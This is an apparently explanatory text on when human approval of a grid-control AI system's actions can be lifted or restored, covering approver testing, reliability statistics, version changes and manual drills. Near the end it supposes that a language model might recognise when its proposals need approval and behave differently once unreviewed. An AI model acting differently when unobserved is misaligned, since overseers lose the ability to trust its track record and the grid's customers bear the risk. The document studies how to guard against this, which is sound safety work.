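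The session must also include good proposals, or the approvers will learn to refuse everything. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions, each participant received nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The researchers wanted enough mistakes to reveal over-reliance without destroying trust, and they told participants only that the system could sometimes be wrong. With the same proportions, 20 wrong proposals require 80 cases. At half an hour each, that is 40 hours, or five hours per operator if eight operators divide the cases equally.

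This probably still overstates the catch rate, because people who encounter a mistake in every fourth case will look harder than people who expect one in fifty or fewer. Matching a failure rate of 2 per cent would take 1,000 cases and 500 hours, which few control rooms could spare. A quicker precaution is to mix the cases into ordinary simulator training, so that approvers don't know which sessions count.

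Trainers should record how often approvers refuse good proposals, because an approver who refuses everything catches every wrong one. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can make people too suspicious and recommend a debriefing after each one. In the grid example, an approver who caught 70 per cent of wrong proposals but refused one good proposal in five would cancel out the gate's whole benefit. Some cases should have no AI proposal, to show how well operators decide unaided. Trainers need this comparison to tell over-reliance from a problem that is too hard.

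Recording what the approver looked at helps show whether a correct refusal was luck. Fallon describes a score that compares an operator's steps with the best sequence. It divides the number of correct steps by the total of correct, unnecessary and missing steps. If an approver should open five displays but opens only four of them, plus one that doesn't matter, the score is 4 divided by 6, or 0.67. An approver who refuses the right proposals but scores near zero is probably guessing.

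### Why two approvers often miss the same mistake

If two approvers each miss 30 per cent of wrong proposals, and their misses are independent, only 9 per cent will get past both. The share is usually higher because some mistakes are harder to see than others, so both approvers tend to miss the same ones.

Suppose three-quarters of wrong proposals are fairly obvious, and each approver misses 10 per cent of them. The rest depend on something the screen hardly shows and neither approver learned to look for, and each misses 90 per cent of those. Each approver then misses 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 30 per cent overall. Both miss

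0.75 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.21

or 21 per cent, more than twice the figure for independent approvers. This happens even if they sit in separate rooms and never speak. Once one approver has missed a mistake, there is a 70 per cent chance that the other will miss it too.

The pair catches 79 per cent of wrong proposals instead of 70. At the worst-case failure rate, that saves another $0.09 million, but the additional wrong refusals would roughly cancel out the saving.

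Trainers can test whether two approvers tend to miss the same mistakes by having each review the same 20 planted mistakes separately. If each misses 6, they should have about 2 misses in common by chance. If they have 4 or 5 in common, they probably share a blind spot, although 20 cases are too few to prove it.

Giving the approvers different information should help more than adding another person at the same screen. One approver could see the AI system's proposal while the other sees only the grid, the repair notices and the list of hospitals, and chooses a district independently. They could also train on different sets of past failures. The order in which they speak matters too. One of the pilots told Zhang and colleagues that a captain should let the first officer give an opinion first, because a first officer who hears the captain's choice will simply agree.

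## Deciding when to lift the gate, and when to restore it

Suppose the AI system in the grid control room sent its first command a year ago. It has met 12 demands, and all 12 of its proposals were right. The managers now want to end the approval requirement, which costs $300,000 each time.

A year without mistakes is weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that made a mistake on 22 per cent of demands would still have a 5 per cent chance of handling a year's 12 demands without one, so the record alone shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure probability is below 22 per cent. Bringing that bound below 1 per cent would take 299 demands in a row without a mistake, or 25 years at 12 a year. Reaching the break-even probability of 0.86 per cent would take about 350, or 29 years. If a wrong action would cost $500 million, reaching break-even would take about 3,500, or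 290 years.

Bishop and colleagues (2011) give the example of a system that handles 4,602 test demands without failing, which is enough for 99 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The calculation assumes that someone notices every failure and that each kind of demand is as likely in the tests as in service. Even if both assumptions held, a control room would need more than 380 years to collect such a record.

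### Combining the record with earlier evidence

These figures ignore everything the assessors learned before the system entered service. Conservative Bayesian inference includes it. Before the first action, the least favourable belief put 80 per cent of the assessors' confidence at a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 and the other 20 per cent at 1 in 10, which gave a limit of 2 per cent. Each clean demand makes 1 in 10 harder to believe, so after a while some lower value becomes the worst case. If z is that value and n is the number of clean demands, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about

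(0.8 × 0.00001 + 0.2 × z × (1 − z)ⁿ) / (0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − z)ⁿ)

The assessor has to find the z that makes this largest. A system with a high z would probably have failed already, and one with a very low z does little damage. The worst value lies in between. Writing z as t/n and leaving out the tiny contribution from the safety claim turns the formula into roughly

(1/n) × t / (4eᵗ + 1)

This is largest when t is about 1.08, where it equals 0.085 divided by n. So the most damaging system that the assessors still consider possible fails about once in every n demands. The approximation holds from about ten demands onwards. With fewer demands, the worst-case failure rate stays at 1 in 10, because the assessors have ruled out anything higher.

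The following table uses the full formula. The gate costs $0.3 million each time.

| Clean demands | Limit on failure probability | Gate saves if the loss is $50m | Gate saves if the loss is $500m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | $0.70m | $7.0m |
| 1 | 1.8% | $0.64m | $6.4m |
| 5 | 1.3% | $0.45m | $4.5m |
| 10 | 0.80% | $0.28m | $2.8m |
| 30 | 0.28% | $0.10m | $0.97m |
| 100 | 0.085% | $0.03m | $0.298m |

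If the loss is $50 million, the gate stops being worth its cost after 10 clean demands, which take ten months. If the loss is $500 million, it takes 100 clean demands, or more than eight years. Bishop and colleagues report a similar result in their later paper on doubt about safety claims. With the same 80 per cent confidence in 1 in 100,000, an assessor needs about 1,000 clean demands before believing a limit of 1 in 10,000, which would take the control room 83 years.

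Ten demands is a short test, and most of the reassurance comes from the assessors' initial 80 per cent confidence in the safety claim. A system that made mistakes on 5 per cent of demands would pass the test 60 per cent of the time, and without the gate it would lose the company about $1.5 million more per demand than with it. To pass, a system would need 23 demands without a mistake if the assessors had begun 60 per cent confident, but only two if they had begun 90 per cent confident. A company that wants to lift the gate early therefore has a reason to overstate its initial confidence, so the assessors should write down the figure before the system enters service and not change it afterwards.

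Past failures give some reason for caution about that figure. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives two examples of software that was unreliable despite expensive checks. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

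### How far ahead a clean record reaches

The limit above covers only the next demand, but an executive who lifts the gate accepts the risk of every demand until someone reviews the decision. Bishop and colleagues address this with an approach they call confidence bootstrapping, in which some initial confidence justifies limited operation, and a clean record from that operation justifies more. Their main example is self-driving vehicles, but the mathematics applies to any new system.

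Their model starts with the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults and so will never fail because of one. It fixes nothing else about the prior belief and again uses the least favourable possibility. It also assumes that demands are independent and that the failure probability is constant. The result is a *confidence horizon*, the amount of future operation for which the assessor can have, say, 95 per cent confidence that nothing will go wrong. The horizon is a multiple of the failure-free operation so far.

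| Confidence wanted in no failure | Horizon equal to past operation | Three times past operation | Five times past operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 80% | 84% |
| 95% | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| 99% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Each cell shows how confident the assessor must have been, before operation began, that the system was free of such faults. For a horizon a hundred times as long as past operation, the required prior confidence is practically the same as the desired confidence, because such a short record adds almost no confidence.

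In one of their examples, a company runs five self-driving vehicles in a restricted site such as a mine. It is 92 per cent confident that they have no dangerous faults and wants 95 per cent confidence in no accidents, so the horizon is five times past operation. After two years without an accident, the company has 120 vehicle-months of experience and a horizon of 600 more, which five vehicles would take ten years to complete. But if the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

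A grid operator who connects the AI system to more substations would likewise use up its horizon faster. The assessors in the grid example accept that the system may have faults, but a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 makes almost no difference over a few dozen demands. With 80 per cent prior confidence, 12 demands without a failure give them 90 per cent confidence that the next 36 will also be free of failures. That horizon lasts three years at the present rate of demands, or one year if the rate triples.

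At 90 per cent confidence, there is still a 10 per cent chance of at least one wrong action in those three years. If each wrong action would cost $500 million, keeping the gate for that period would save about $36 million and cost $10.8 million. The horizon is therefore more useful for setting a review date than for deciding whether to lift the gate.

The method also has limits. Bishop and colleagues think complete freedom from faults is plausible for a simple safety monitor but not generally for the complex, learned functions of a self-driving car. If the assessor claims only that the failure probability is below some small figure, no amount of failure-free operation can bring the estimate below that figure. A single accident also destroys all the confidence gained from the record.

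### What counts as a clean demand

The operator has to count every wrong proposal as a failure, even if the approver stopped it, because the approver's interventions make the record of what happened on the grid better than the system's own record. If the approver catches 70 per cent of mistakes, a system that is wrong 1 time in 10 does harm only 3 times in 100. Over a year of 12 demands, it would have a 69 per cent chance of doing no harm but only a 28 per cent chance of making no mistakes. If the operator could count only harmful actions, it would need 33 demands without harm, instead of 10 without a mistake, before lifting the gate in the $50 million case. If the approver asked for a smaller action, reviewers should judge the original proposal.

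Refused proposals are harder to judge because nobody sees what they would have done. Engineers should simulate each refused action afterwards, using the stored snapshot of the grid, and ask someone who doesn't know the approver's decision to judge the result. Counting every refusal as clean would hide the mistakes the gate exists to stop, but counting every refusal as a mistake by the AI system would be unfair. Approvers in the example refuse 1 good proposal in 25, so even a perfect system would have a one-in-three chance of at least one "failure" in ten demands. If the reviewer can't tell whether a proposal was right, it shouldn't count as a clean demand. If several such cases build up, the operator should also recalculate the limit as if one of them had been a mistake.

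Approved actions need the same review. The system may disconnect the wrong district and the overload may still end safely, in which case operators who check only for blackouts would record a success.

Demands also differ. As in shadow operation, five overloads in one storm are much weaker evidence than five overloads in five storms. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict performance in winter. The calculation above treated all 12 yearly demands as one use class. If they are split into the four classes defined earlier, and evidence from one class doesn't count toward another, the waiting times are much longer.

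| Use class | Demands a year | Years to 10 clean demands | Years to 100 clean demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute, all other lines in service | 7 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Reroute, another line already out | 3 | 3.3 | 33 |
| Shed load, mild weather | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Shed load, heatwave or storm | 1 | 10 | 100 |

For load shedding, an operating record alone is therefore not a practical reason to lift the gate.

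### Carrying a record over to a new version

If the count restarted at zero with every new version and the supplier released one version a year, the count would never exceed seven, even in the busiest class. The gate would then stay in place indefinitely, however well each version performed.

The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 is nearly that strict, accepting past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. They consider it reasonable to object that this is too harsh, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. The old record is still relevant after such a change, but somewhat less so, and it is hard to say how much less.

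They propose that the assessor state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and why. Engineers may have built the new version by better methods or removed known defects from the old one. They may also have added an independent safety monitor, so that the new version can fail only where the old one would have failed too. A change in operating conditions can also justify confidence, for example if the earlier tests were deliberately harder than normal service. None of these reasons is conclusive, since a repair can introduce new faults, and the remaining doubt should reflect how often similar changes have made things worse.

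Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how much that doubt matters for self-driving cars. To be 95 per cent confident that a car causes no more deaths per mile than an average American driver (about one per 92 million miles), an assessor relying on the driving record alone needs 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the average driver needs only 69 million, while one who starts with 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million.

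Suppose the company releases a new version after the old one has driven those 69 million miles. The new version needs no further driving if the assessor is certain that it is no worse. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80 per cent confidence, it needs 170 million, far more than the old version needed.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this apparent paradox to the difference in prior evidence. The assessor had strong direct evidence about the old version's design but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If the same design evidence exists for the new version, the assessor should use it. An enormous record for the old version can even make matters worse, because the assessor becomes convinced that the old version was extremely good, and the least favourable explanation is then that the new one is worse.

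Salako and colleagues found that the wording of the claim also matters, because different wordings can lead to different conclusions from the same record. Being 95 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, whatever the quality of the old one, is a stronger claim than being 95 per cent confident of this overall. They warn assessors against choosing the wording that gives the most favourable result.

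For a control room, the discount used earlier for borrowed test results gives a rough guide, with the doubt now being the chance that retraining has made the old record worthless. After 10 clean demands, even a 5 per cent doubt raises the limit above the $50 million break-even, and the operator has to restore the gate. After 30, the operator could accept a doubt of about one in three. This shortcut is less cautious than the published methods because it assumes that the doubt has nothing to do with how good the old version was. The operator has a reason to keep collecting evidence after the tenth clean demand, since a longer record makes it more likely that the gate can stay lifted after the next update.

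### Other grounds for lifting

An operator can also reduce the possible loss instead of waiting for a record. At the initial limit of 2 per cent, the gate isn't worth its cost if a wrong action would cost less than about $21 million. If the loss is proportional to the power disconnected, and 20 megawatts corresponds to $50 million, a hard limit of 8 megawatts would reduce the loss to $20 million, and the operator could do without approval from the first demand. But disconnecting 8 megawatts would not have relieved the overloaded line in the July case, which needed 18. The loss may also depend more on which customers lose power than on how many megawatts are disconnected, since a hospital uses little electricity compared with a factory.

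An independent safety layer can stop wrong actions without waiting for a person. It would have to stop at least 57 per cent of the wrong actions that now get past the automatic checks in the $50 million case, and about 96 per cent in the $500 million case. It might, for example, block any disconnection that affects a hospital unless the hospital's generator is reporting that it is ready. Bishop and colleagues caution that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness without reference to the system it monitors, so a new version of the AI system may require a new estimate.

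The British nuclear industry has used this approach. When regulators assessed the software that would shut down the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s, experts couldn't agree that it would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The reactor also had a simpler hardware shutdown system. A review of the whole plant showed that one software failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because the hardware could support a stronger reliability claim than before. Bishop and colleagues report that the regulators accepted the plant on that basis, and that extensive testing later supported the 1 in 1,000 figure.

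Control rooms that use the same system can pool their records. Ten of them with 12 demands a year each would reach 100 clean demands in ten months. They would need similar grids, the same model version, the same definition of a mistake and an agreement to report every mistake. If the loss is $50 million, 100 pooled demands would justify lifting the gate as long as the chance that the other sites' records are worthless is below about 40 per cent. If the loss is $500 million, that chance would have to be almost zero with 100 demands, and below 4 per cent even with 1,000. If all ten companies lifted their gates at the same time, the same fault could affect them all in the same heatwave, so it would be safer for one of them to go first.

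| Ground for lifting | What it requires if the loss is $50m | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operating record | 10 clean demands in the use class | Depends heavily on the initial 80% confidence |
| Limit on the loss | A wrong action costs less than $21m | A small action may not solve the problem |
| Independent safety layer | It stops 57% of the remaining wrong actions | It may miss the same mistakes as the AI system |
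| Pooled records | 100 clean demands, with less than 40% doubt that they apply | Other grids may be too different |

For load shedding, a limit on the loss and an independent safety layer are more promising than a record because neither depends on how often the AI system has to act. They also work together. If the limit halves the loss, the safety layer has to stop far fewer wrong actions.

### Gradual lifting or a permanent gate

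A common proposal for AI agents is *graduated autonomy*, in which people relax the approval requirement as an agent proves reliable but keep closer oversight of actions that are risky or hard to reverse. This makes sense for agents that take hundreds of steps to complete a task, because they build up a track record within days.

Rerouting power with all other lines in service is somewhat like this. The system builds a record of 10 clean demands in about 17 months, operators can usually reverse a mistake, and a permanent gate would cost $2.1 million a year, so lifting the gate gradually is reasonable.

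Load shedding in a heatwave, by contrast, comes up about once a year, so the approval costs only $0.3 million a year and takes half an hour. If a wrong action would cost $500 million, the gate could still save $2.8 million on each demand after ten clean years. It would be worth its cost even if the approver caught only 8 per cent of wrong proposals. With so few demands, the agent can't build a long enough record to justify autonomy within anyone's lifetime, so the operator should treat this gate as permanent unless a limit on the loss or a new safety layer changes the calculation.

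Approvers at a permanent gate may stop checking if they see only good proposals. In the $50 million case, the gate is still worthwhile after 10 clean demands only if the approver catches at least 75 per cent of wrong proposals, and the example assumes 70 per cent. A company that keeps a gate for decades has to keep testing its approvers throughout.

Another objection to graduated autonomy is that a record earned under approval only shows how the system behaves when a person reviews its proposals. A search program would propose the same actions with or without review. A language model might be able to tell whether its proposals need approval, and nobody can be sure that it would propose the same actions when they don't. The first actions after the gate is lifted therefore deserve as much scrutiny, after the fact, as the first actions under it.

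### Lifting in steps

The executive who approved the system for service should also decide when to lift the gate, using criteria written before the record began. The decision should cover one use class and one version of the system.

The operator can lift part of a gate first. For rerouting with all other lines in service, it could stop requiring approval for single switching actions in calm weather after 10 clean demands. Longer switching sequences and night shifts with few staff could still need approval until the record reaches 20 clean demands. The system might also have to announce each action three minutes ahead so that staff can veto it. This is weaker than approval, but it gives them a chance to spot an obvious mistake.

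Another option is to require approval for a random quarter of demands. This requires a quarter as many reviews, or about two a year at seven demands a year, and gives approvers some practice. The selection has to be random because approvers who choose which proposals to review will probably pick the ones that look odd, and the sample will be unrepresentative of the rest.

Reviewers should continue to judge every action after the gate is lifted, or the record will stop growing. Permission to act without approval should also expire. A limit of one year or 12 demands, whichever comes first, is well within the confidence horizon for a class with 10 clean demands. If nobody renews the permission, the gate returns, so a company can't leave an outdated decision in force by forgetting about it.

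### Restoring the gate

Restoring a gate should be much easier than lifting it. An unnecessary restoration costs $0.3 million per demand, while leaving a bad system ungated could lose $3.2 million. Any shift operator should be able to restore the gate immediately without having to prove that something is wrong, but only the executive should be able to lift it again.

A single wrong action is enough reason to restore the gate, because it makes the safety claim almost certainly false. A cautious assessor then has to go back to assuming the worst case of 1 in 10.

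Zhao and colleagues consider a company that blames a death on bad luck and asks to continue testing an unchanged car. In one of their examples, the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence in the design and wants to support a claim that the car is somewhat safer than the average driver. Their formula requires about 190 million miles if nobody dies and 3.9 billion after one death. A similar increase for a control-room system would in effect mean that its record could never justify lifting the gate again, so the company has to find the cause and repair it. The repaired system is a new version, and Bishop and colleagues note that repairs to machine-learning systems may not make them steadily safer, because the failure probability could move up and down.

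Wrong actions happen too rarely to be the only warning. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose linking claims in a safety case to measurements that engineers can take continually while the system runs. Confidence in a claim rises gradually while the linked measurement stays within a set threshold, and drops at once if the measurement crosses it.

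The method divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r good results and s bad ones, belief is r / (r + s + 2), disbelief is s / (r + s + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. Twelve demands, all with good results, give a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14. A single demand for load shedding, also with a good result, gives a belief of 0.33 and an uncertainty of 0.67, because there is so little evidence.

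Herd and Heinemann demonstrate this on software that detects traffic cones at simulated roadworks. In the original tests, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.96. They added uncertainty by hand because they didn't know how good the test data were. In operation, a monitor checks each video frame to see whether the software has missed too large a share of the nearby cones. They depart from ordinary Bayesian updating so that a violation has an immediate effect. With simple counting, one failure after 100 successes would raise the estimated failure probability only from about 1 to 2 per cent.

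The size of the penalty is chosen rather than derived from the data, and the demonstration took place in a simulator. But the asymmetry suits a gate, because restoring it late does more harm than a false alarm. A control room could compare the system's predicted flows with the real ones every hour, including hours when no action is needed, which would give it thousands of readings a year instead of 12. These readings can show whether the system's predictions about the grid are getting less accurate, but not whether it would choose the right district.

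The operator should write down the triggers in advance.

| Trigger | Example | Where the gate returns | Before lifting it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | The system disconnects the wrong district | Every use class the same fault could affect | Find the cause, repair it and assess the result as a new version |
| Near miss | An automatic check stops a command to the wrong breaker | The use class concerned | Explain the mistake, count it as a failure and repeat the earlier tests |
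| Drift | Predicted flows are more than 5 per cent wrong for a week | Every class that relies on the predictions | Correct the model or the sensors and replay recent overloads |
| Failed audit | The log is missing two proposals | Every class whose record depends on that log | Recover the evidence or restart the count |

A near miss should count as a failure of the AI system even though another safeguard worked. If the company treats it as a success for the safeguard, the system's record will stay clean until the safeguard fails too.

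### Running the grid without the AI system

The gate relies on people who can take over when the approver refuses, but operators get less practice once the AI system acts alone. If the share of overloads they mishandle rose from 5 to 20 per cent after several years, a restored gate would lose money, as the earlier calculation showed. Lifting the gate would then be practically irreversible, because a company that no longer trusted the AI system would have to either let it keep acting alone or rely on staff who could no longer do the work.

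Before lifting the gate, the company should therefore require a drill to prove that the staff can run the process without the AI system, since a line in the emergency plan about switching to manual control doesn't prove it. In the drill, the trainers turn off the AI system and every screen that depends on it, then give the shift an overload to resolve. They measure how long the operators take and whether the grid stays within its limits. The emergency plan in the July case allowed 12 minutes for a manual remedy, so an operator who takes 25 fails the drill, even if the remedy is right.

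The number of drills depends on how low an error rate the company wants to show. If operators make no mistakes in 14 drills, the company can be 95 per cent confident that they mishandle fewer than 20 per cent of overloads. Three drills for each of five shift teams would be enough. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 drills without a mistake. The drills should cover load shedding in severe weather as well as rerouting, and the newest operators should take part, since some of them may never have worked without the AI system.

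Short drills miss problems that develop slowly. Once a year, before the summer, the control room could work for three days without the AI system, with the simulator supplying the overloads. The exercise would include shift changes, tired staff and coordination with neighbouring control rooms, and might reveal that a routine forecast or alarm list now comes only from the AI system. The staff should also practise putting the system back into service, starting with a period when it can propose actions but not carry them out.

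If the staff fail, the company shouldn't lift any more gates until those staff have trained and passed. Restoring the gates already lifted won't be enough, because approvers who can't manage an overload themselves won't know what to do instead if they refuse the AI system's proposal. For the classes in which the AI system already acts alone, operators can work out their own remedy for each overload before they see what it did. This gives them back some of the practice they lost to the AI system and gives reviewers a second opinion on every action.
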